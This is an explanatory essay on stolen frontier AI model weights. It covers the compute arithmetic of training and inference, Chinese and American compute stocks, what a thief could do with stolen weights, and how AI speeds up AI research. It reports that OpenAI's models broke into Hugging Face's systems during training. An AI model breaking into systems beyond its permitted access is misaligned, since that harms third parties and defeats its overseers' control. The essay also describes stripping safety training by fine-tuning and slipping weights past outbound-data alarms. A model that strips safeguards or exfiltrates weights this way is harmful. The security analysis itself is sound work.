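# Stolen AI model weights as a substitute for compute, and the protection of models kept abroad

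## What model weights are and what it costs to make and run them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence system learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or even trillions of them. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. Finding good values for so many numbers takes vast computing power, or "compute", but copying the resulting file takes very little. A company or state that is short of compute could therefore gain by stealing the weights of someone else's model. Theft matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Some of these run in data centres outside the developer's home country, where the weights may be easier to steal.

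### How training sets the weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it represents the text as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies those lists by its weights and adds up the products.

Training starts from random weights, so the model's first predictions are useless. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error, which is large when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. It then works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. The standard training run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*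 (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how performance grows with size, had 250,000 such steps, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 131 billion tokens, and developers now train on trillions.

A model's weights jointly produce its abilities. No engineer decides what any single weight should be, and a skill such as translation isn't stored in one place in the file. A copy of the weights has the same abilities as the original because the same numbers in the same layers perform the same arithmetic, whoever owns the machine. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and points out that someone holding them would need little else. They would need compute to run the model, which RAND then priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They would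 also need the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which RAND thinks an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights. They would no longer need the training data or the chips that processed it.

### Four uses of compute

Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. They use it for research experiments, a main training run, later training and inference.

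Long before training the model that customers will see, researchers run experiments. They train smaller models to learn which data, layouts and settings work, generate artificial training text, and sometimes train whole models that they never release. The main training run, or pre-training, then trains one large model on the full body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but rather poor at answering a question, so the developer goes on to post-training. This changes the weights again, using examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages alter the same set of numbers, so the finished file holds the product of both. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, and its cost recurs with every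 request.

Outsiders know only roughly how AI companies divide their compute spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI systems, estimated from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. They put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

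"Final run" in these figures covers both pre-training and post-training, so the rest is mostly experiments. The figures cover only three companies, and Denain and Wu attach wide error bars to each. They also measure spending rather than computation. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments could account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Post-training's share is even less certain. For OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI could only assume that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. Budgets have also grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Estimates of how much a thief saves depend on which of these costs they include.

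### The arithmetic of training and inference

Two rules of thumb are used to estimate compute from a model's size. They are simplest to apply to a dense model, which uses every parameter (here, every weight) to process every token. N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

As a token passes forward through the layers, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Hence:

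**inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N**

Training includes the same forward pass and adds a backward one. The backward pass has two jobs, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains: to calculate how the error depends on each parameter, and how it depends on each intermediate result. Each job takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so a training token costs 2N + 4N operations, and the whole run costs:

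**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

Kaplan and colleagues gave both approximations in 2020, and the factor of 6 is still standard. It appears, for instance, in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how models improve with scale.

Training a hypothetical dense model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would require 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip time needed depends on the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts at around 30 to 50% for large training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that, the run would take about 84 million chip-hours, or 35,000 chips working for 100 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost close to $170 million, not counting any experiments beforehand. RAND cites figures of the same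 order of magnitude for real models, a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Running the imaginary model takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Dividing the training rule by the inference rule cancels N and leaves 3 × D, so training the model takes as much arithmetic as processing 60 trillion tokens with it. The idea that stolen weights can substitute for the chips that trained them rests on this gap between training the model and running it. The gap is somewhat narrower in chip-hours, because chips usually reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed in inference than in training.

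Both rules leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, it typically took less than 10% of the total compute. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula that includes it. In a model with a standard layout, the extra compute, as a fraction of 2N, is the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). With a width of 10,000, a text of 1,000 tokens adds under 1%. For that width, a text of 120,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, adds another 2N, which doubles the compute per token.

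Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish N or D, which creates a larger uncertainty. Epoch AI can estimate GPT-4's training compute, for example, only from second-hand reports, and it considers that such estimates could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

### When only part of the model is active

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. In these models, a layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the router chooses from 256 experts in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2, both Chinese models.

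The two rules keep the same form for such a model, but N now counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token. The operator still has to keep every expert loaded in memory, because the router may select any of them for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the French model Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token. It therefore needs the compute of a 13-billion-parameter model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one.

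The difference is much larger in newer designs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The following figures apply the rules to this model and to a dense model of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

| | Trinity Large | Dense model of the same size |
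| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 400 billion |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| File size at two bytes per parameter | 800 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes |

The mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute for both training and inference by a factor of about 31 but does not shrink the file. The two models would not be equally capable, because a dense model does more computation on each token. Still, the table shows why a parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a model cost to make.

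### The size of the file

The storage a model needs depends on its total number of parameters and the space each one takes up. BF16, a common format listed in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, so one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Operators often round the weights to a coarser format before running a model, usually with a small loss of quality. At one byte each, the same trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte.

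Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized solid-state drive, but that is still a conspicuous amount of data to send out over a network. In 2024 RAND already assumed that frontier models reached terabytes and would grow, and it argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Limits on outgoing data rely on this. Size does not protect the architecture in the same way, because RAND observes that it is compact enough for an engineer to memorise.

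### Closed and open weights

A developer with closed weights keeps the file to itself and sells access to the model. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and only the output comes back. Anyone may download open weights, run them on their own hardware and modify them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites Anthropic's Claude as a closed model and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an open one. "Open source" is a related term that refers to public source code, and a model can be both open-weight and open-source. The American companies OpenAI, Meta and Google also offer some open-weight models.

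Theft is an issue only for closed weights. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it has no further value. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would mean that the strongest weights are still ones it cannot download. Developers must keep even closed weights loaded on machines that accept outside requests, because customers expect answers at any hour, and this limits how far developers can isolate the weights.

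### Why a shortcut round compute matters

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the restrictions on the grounds that China uses such chips, and supercomputers built from them, to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, and that it seeks to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, while applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. Licensing data reported in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* show approvals for nearly 900,000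 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026. But a regulation in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

These measures work by making compute scarce, which most hinders experiments and large training runs because they need the most compute. A Chinese developer with the finished weights of an American frontier model would need chips only to run it.

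## The argument that stolen weights replace training compute

The claim that stolen weights can stand in for chips has four premises:

1. The weights embody the compute that the developer spent on them.
2. Copying them costs almost nothing by comparison.
3. The thief has enough chips to run the model.
4. The thief has the code to run it, or can rebuild that code.

If all four hold, the thief does not have to train the model. RAND gives much the same reasoning for studying the protection of weights rather than of training data or source code, and it considers unrestricted misuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible".

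The conclusion applies only to the training run. Whoever steals the weights would still need a great many chips to offer the model to millions of people.

### What the weights embody

Weights "embody" compute only figuratively. A thief gets the abilities that the compute produced, but can't recover the compute to train something else. The theft therefore saves whatever the thief would otherwise have had to spend to get an equally capable model, which may be more or less than the developer spent.

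Stolen weights are likely to replace more compute if the thief's own methods are worse. Epoch AI counts only the final run as a model's training compute, and by that measure OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than the earlier GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developers use such experiments to learn how to get more out of the final run, and a thief who takes the finished weights gets the benefit.

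The same amount of compute produces a less capable model when the developer's methods are worse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pre-trained its Grok 4 on more data than any model before it. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not rate it markedly above smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A developer without such improvements would need a larger training run to match its rival's model, and could avoid that run by stealing the rival's weights.

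Stolen weights save less compute if the thief had another way to get a similar model with little compute, such as downloading open weights or training on a closed model's answers. The saving also shrinks over time, because better methods let later developers match an old model with less compute than the original took.

Stolen weights reflect the results of the developer's experiments, but a thief can't tell from them which data the developer rejected or which settings failed, and would want to know both before training a successor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay by the company that makes Claude, argues that finding algorithmic improvements takes a lot of compute, because more chips allow more experiments. A thief who was short of chips before the theft would still be short of them for that work, so the gain from stealing the weights may not last.

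### What copying costs

A one-gigabit-per-second connection can move a two-terabyte file in about four and a half hours. Moving the file takes negligible effort compared with a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

That comparison leaves out the cost of reaching the file. An intruder may need months of skilled work or an employee's help, and may still fail. A defender can also slow the copying. If a thief could take out only ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, two terabytes would take 200 days. Even so, a break-in would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to match the price of the training run in the next example. Most would-be thieves probably lack the skill or access rather than the money, and spending more doesn't always solve that.

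### One training run and ten thousand copies

Grok 4 is a convenient example because Epoch AI still listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models have presumably passed it, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can only estimate the training compute of most closed models. For example, Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

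The example needs four more numbers, all of them assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
| Useful speed per chip in training | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Assumption: 40% of an H100's peak |
| Useful speed per chip in inference | 1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Assumption: 10% of an H100's peak |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Assumption, not a figure for Grok 4 |
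| Output of each running copy | 50 tokens per second | Assumption |

With 100,000 chips, training takes:

**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days**

Running the model takes two operations per active parameter per token, so 10,000 copies need:

**10,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 1,000 chips**

A "copy" here means one stream of output, such as a conversation or a task the model is working on. Many streams can share one set of loaded weights, so each copy doesn't need its own file. Each stream produces about 37 words a second, far more than a person can type.

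An organisation with only 1,000 chips would need about 40 years to carry out this training run. If it stole the weights, it could run 10,000 copies as soon as it got the software working. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, the training run would cost about $690 million, while renting 1,000 chips would cost $48,000 a day, or $17.5 million a year. That rental comes to roughly a tenth of a cent per thousand tokens, which fits with RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent.

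The advantage disappears as the number of copies grows, because theft replaces the compute needed to train the model but not the compute needed to run many copies of it. Running a million copies takes about 100,000 chips, as many as training did, and the chips are needed for as long as the copies run, whereas training took 145 days.

Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws the same distinction in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argues that a country can steal weights and copy methods, so what matters in the long run is how much AI it has the chips to use. He also says that training a model takes much less compute than delivering it at scale. OpenAI's 2024 budget supports this claim only if "training" means final training runs, which cost the company less than inference,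 and not all of its research, which cost more.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this trend continues, each successful theft will spare the thief a larger training run. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would keep the same 100,000 chips busy for two years. The compute needed to run a model depends on its active parameters, which need not grow nearly as fast, since developers can also spend extra training compute on more data or more reinforcement learning. Longer outputs may offset part of the saving, however, because recent models often produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

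### What the sum leaves out

When a model is writing, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, which a count of operations leaves out. Epoch AI, in a study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, divides inference into two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token.

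Huawei's newest chip for this second stage, the Ascend 950DT, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision and read 4 terabytes per second from memory. Suppose one chip could hold the example's 100 billion active parameters at one byte each and served a single stream. To produce 50 tokens per second, it would have to read 5 terabytes per second, which is more than the chip can read, while using only 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators get round this limit by batching, which means reading the weights once and applying them to many streams together. The example's figure of ten copies per chip depends on batching working well.

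A mixture-of-experts model makes this harder, because memory has to hold all of its parameters. If the model in the example had one trillion parameters in total, at one byte each, they would fill seven 950DTs and leave almost no room for anything else. With a hundred or more streams in a batch, nearly every expert is used at every step, so the chips would have to read the whole terabyte 50 times a second, which takes the bandwidth of 13 chips. At ten streams per chip, 13 chips would serve 130 streams, so the estimate of 1,000 chips for 10,000 copies still holds, but with no margin. A real operator might need several times as many.

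Long contexts use more memory and bandwidth because the chip stores results for every earlier token in a stream and rereads them for each new one. They also require more arithmetic, and a context as long as a novel can double the compute per token. An automated programmer working through a large codebase needs contexts of that length, so 10,000 such workers would need considerably more than 1,000 chips.

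These omissions raise the cost of running a stolen model at scale, but they do little to protect the developer from a thief with modest aims, who could run about a hundred copies on a dozen or so suitable chips. Renting those chips costs less than $30 an hour at the price assumed above, so the premise that the thief has enough chips holds for many criminal groups as well as for states.

The thief's chips may also differ from the ones the developer wrote its software for. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's, and it expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Running a finished model is easier. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to power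 training runs. The engineers who got those models working would have relevant experience for running a stolen one. Unfamiliar hardware would probably delay a thief and make the model run somewhat less efficiently, without making the weights useless.

### How much compute China and the United States have

Chinese developers are the usual test case for the argument, because export controls limit their supply of chips and they have the expertise to use a frontier model. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese users could access in early 2026, in China or in rented data centres abroad.

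| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk puts this at about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models arrived at nearly the same total. ChinaTalk doubts the number is accurate much beyond its order of magnitude, mainly because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that this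 is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million, close to ChinaTalk's figure excluding rented chips.

The American side has far more compute. In one-line summaries of its research, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Schneider, speaking in the summer of 2026, put the rest of the world ahead of China by ten or twelve to one, counting both chip production and access to the cloud. His newsletter's estimate from the spring implies about six to one. Such ratios differ partly because some count installed chips while others count new production, where China is further behind.

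Anthropic's essay, published in May 2026, cites two of the starkest comparisons. One analysis found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Washington reads these numbers. It competes with Chinese developers, and the essay asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, which would hinder its rivals or help its own sales. Anthropic also stands to gain if fewer chips go to China because it is a very large buyer of computing power. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

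The Huawei figure seems roughly right. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output, and at no more than 6% even at the extremes of the uncertainty range. But the figure compares the annual output of two companies, not the compute of China and America. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China has other chipmakers besides Huawei, as well as smuggled, imported and rented chips. The ratio of 11 to one applies to a future in which the government has adopted the tighter controls that Anthropic recommends.

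Export policy could also move the ratio the other way. CFR calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Approvals reported through May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 advanced chips. If all were H200s and reached their buyers, they would add almost a third to ChinaTalk's total.

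### What those totals mean for a thief

About 1.8 million of the H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts are in China. A thief would probably use only these, since putting stolen weights on a rented machine abroad would expose them to the machine's owner. Under the worked example's assumptions, one percent of these chips, or 18,000 H100-equivalents, would run 180,000 copies of the model. A chip shortage would therefore not stop a Chinese state agency or large company from making serious use of a stolen model.

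H100-equivalents may even understate what China can run. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with an earlier version of the export rules and sold about 1.5 million of them to China before April 2025. The H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, so together they count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20's memory bandwidth is much better than its arithmetic speed suggests, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably superior to the H100 for inference. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* also suggest that arithmetic speed is a poor measure of the ability to run models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

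On the same totals, China could carry out a training run the size of Grok 4's without stealing anything. The run would use 100,000 H100-equivalents, or between 5% and 6% of the country's stock, for 145 days. Stealing such a model would save China as a whole a modest share of its compute. A run five times as large would use 28% of the stock for the same period, so stealing that model would save a substantial share. The share would be even larger for a single company, because no one developer controls all of the country's chips.

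Concentrating enough chips in one place is also difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, which they probably don't, the whole site would need six months for the example's training run. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the Huawei site's capacity. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips in constant communication, and smuggled chips may work poorly in clusters of that size because Nvidia won't maintain them. Inference can be split among small groups of chips, and the groups don't need to communicate with one another. A country that stole a frontier model could therefore run it on scattered, second-rate chips, though it would have struggled to train the model on them.

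Stolen weights would not give a Chinese company enough compute to serve customers on OpenAI's scale while the rest of the country's AI industry carried on as before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used between 10% and 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly the share that ChinaTalk assigns to all Chinese users combined. Chips running the stolen model would also be unavailable for experiments or for the models that Chinese companies already sell.

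### Weights without the code

One objection is that a file of weights isn't a working program. It contains large tables of numbers, usually labeled, and the thief must know how to use them. The sizes of the tables show the width of the layers, and the labels may show the number of layers and experts. Other design choices leave little or no trace in the file. The thief may have to work out how the model divides its attention calculations, which simple mathematical function it applies between multiplications, how it tracks word order and how many experts the router picks for each token. The thief also needs the tokenizer, the table that turns text into numbered tokens, and developers usually store it separately.

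Small mistakes in rebuilding the software that runs a stolen model can be hard to spot. A program with one wrong setting may still produce fluent text while performing worse than the original, and the thief may not know how good the original was. Even for open models, whose developers publish descriptions and code, other people's early versions of the software have sometimes contained errors that made the output worse. A closed model with an unusual design would be harder to reconstruct.

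A thief can, however, test guesses about the architecture by measuring how well each candidate version of the model predicts a few pages of text. Because language models are built to predict text, the correct version should do better than the others. Each test takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Such tests lend some support to RAND's view that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. How long this would take depends mostly on how far the developer has departed from published designs.

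In most thefts, the thief might get the code needed to run the weights as well as the weights themselves. A machine that answers customers' requests must have both, so an intruder who gains full control of it can probably take both. The code is far smaller than the weights, and copying it out would be much harder to notice. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights for similar reasons. Researchers need to know the architecture to improve the model, and engineers need it to make the model run efficiently, but few people who use the weights need to be able to read the whole file. A thief who failed to copy the code could try to recruit or hire someone who had worked with it.

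The objection is stronger when someone takes the file from a place that doesn't hold the code, such as a backup or a storage system, or when the code suits only one kind of hardware. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and software tuned for those wouldn't run on a Huawei chip or an H20 without rewriting. But even code that the thief couldn't run would show the order of the calculations, which the weights don't contain. Adapting that code would be the kind of work the thief's engineers already do when they move an open model to a new chip.

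## What a thief can do with stolen weights and how long the gain lasts

A company that sells access to a closed model can read its customers' requests, refuse some of them and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A thief who has the weights and working software avoids these controls and can run the model in secret, alter it, or use it to develop better ones. The value of the theft depends on what the thief could have had without stealing and how soon the developer builds a better model.

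### Uses of a stolen model

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model unchanged. An army or intelligence service could have it translate intercepted messages, write software or look for security holes without a foreign company seeing the requests. According to a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, the Chinese military already uses American open models and would probably use stolen ones too. The piece also warns that a stolen model could help Chinese hackers write malware that escapes detection and find flaws that a program's makers don't know about. An army or intelligence service would gain little if its own models were nearly as good.

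A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which stay on the developer's machines. Others are in the weights, because post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo much of that training by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples in which the model complies. Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training, so it is within reach of groups that could never have built the model. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee names mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses of a model altered in this way.

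With more chips, the thief could train the model further, for example on secret documents or on tasks that matter to its military, and would pay only for the additional training. It could also have the model write training material for smaller models that cost less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its R1 model this way to teach smaller models to reason. The Cipher Brief's contributor fears that Chinese companies could do the same with unreleased American models, and so get round the export controls on chips.

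Finally, the thief could use the model for AI research, having it write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. The weights would reveal little about how the developer made the model. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question it about them. One commenter on the post doubts that such questioning would reveal much.

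### Why selling access is a weak motive

Banerjee expects that selling the stolen model to the public would fail, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices for the same model. The thief might do better with a model the developer had not yet released. Banerjee assumes that the developer would then release its best model and undercut the thief, though he concedes that corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer's response.

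A public service would also expose the theft. During training, a developer can teach its model an unusual response to a secret phrase. It could then type that phrase into a rival service it suspects and check for the response. For a government, the diplomatic damage from being caught could easily outweigh the revenue.

These objections apply less to a large Chinese company, which already has chips and customers. It could use the stolen model to train a cheaper one and sell that under its own name, which would make the theft harder to prove. The Cipher Brief's contributor warns of this kind of competition, with Chinese rivals offering similar abilities at much lower prices. Even so, the company would profit mainly from a better model of its own.

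A thief could instead sell the file to another government. Banerjee suggests some governments might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights would be worth the price to them, partly because open models may be only a couple of months behind.

### Three models a thief might take

A thief who steals a closed model that the public can already use gains only a few months if a similar open model can be downloaded by then. During those months the thief could also have paid for access to the original, although the developer would have seen the requests and blocked some of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed model's lead over the best open one at 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That lead is about 50 points on Arena's chess-style rating scale, so voters would prefer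 the closed model's answer about 57% of the time. Votes on chat answers probably understate the difference on long, difficult tasks.

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth far more, because outsiders can't buy access to it and no open model matches it. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes the company's research five times faster, and supposes that a thief could get the same speed-up. A thief who lacks the chips for experiments would gain less, but even a much smaller speed-up would improve every model it built afterwards. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may not be especially valuable to steal.

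A model stolen for one cyber operation has to stay useful for only a few weeks. An intelligence service trying to break into a particular network can therefore ignore whether a better model appears in six months, and it may need only a handful of chips. A contributor to The Cipher Brief describes a test in which a model took more than 246 actions to get into a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, an American credit-rating company. Models have also broken into real systems. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, as Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The thief's advantage may be brief, because a developer that discovers a theft can use its own copy of the model to find the same security holes and get them repaired, but the repairs can't recover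 data the thief has already copied.

### How long a seven-point gain lasts

A hypothetical example helps show the difference between a one-time gain and a lasting one. Suppose a leading developer's models improve by 14 points a year on a capability index, a follower's improve by 10, and the follower is 7 points behind. These numbers are roughly on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on that index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

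The follower now steals the leader's best model and builds on it. The gap falls to zero, then grows by 4 points a year:

**7 ÷ (14 − 10) = 1.75 years, or 21 months**

The result changes if the stolen model also helps the follower to improve faster.

| Follower's pace after the theft (points a year) | Gap after one year | Gap after 21 months | Time until the gap is 7 points again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
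| 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 months |
| 12 | 2 | 3.5 | 42 months |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Without the theft, the follower would have been 14 points behind after 21 months. With it, the follower is closer than that even at its old pace of 10 points a year, because the theft has saved it 8.4 months of its own work. This assumes that the follower can train a successor from the stolen weights. If it can only run the stolen model, its own models start 7 points lower and take 8.4 months to catch up with the stolen one. By then the leader is almost 10 points ahead, and the stolen model is of little further use to the follower.

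Whether the follower can reach a pace of 14 depends on why it was slower. A stolen model won't make up for a shortage of chips, but it may help if the follower's researchers were slower because they had weaker AI models. So the dispute over how long the gain lasts is largely about how much models speed up AI research.

### How much models speed up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Most of the recent figures therefore come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

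Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operates without people. The figure describes how people and Claude divide the work and doesn't directly measure how much faster it gets done.

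OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, finish research tasks unaided. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run finished models. The agents seldom do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

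OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the second answer means that a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without them, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. People may answer such hypothetical questions carelessly, but the figure is well below the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026.

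Another estimate starts from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, calculates from this that each researcher's output more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. More code also needs more checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

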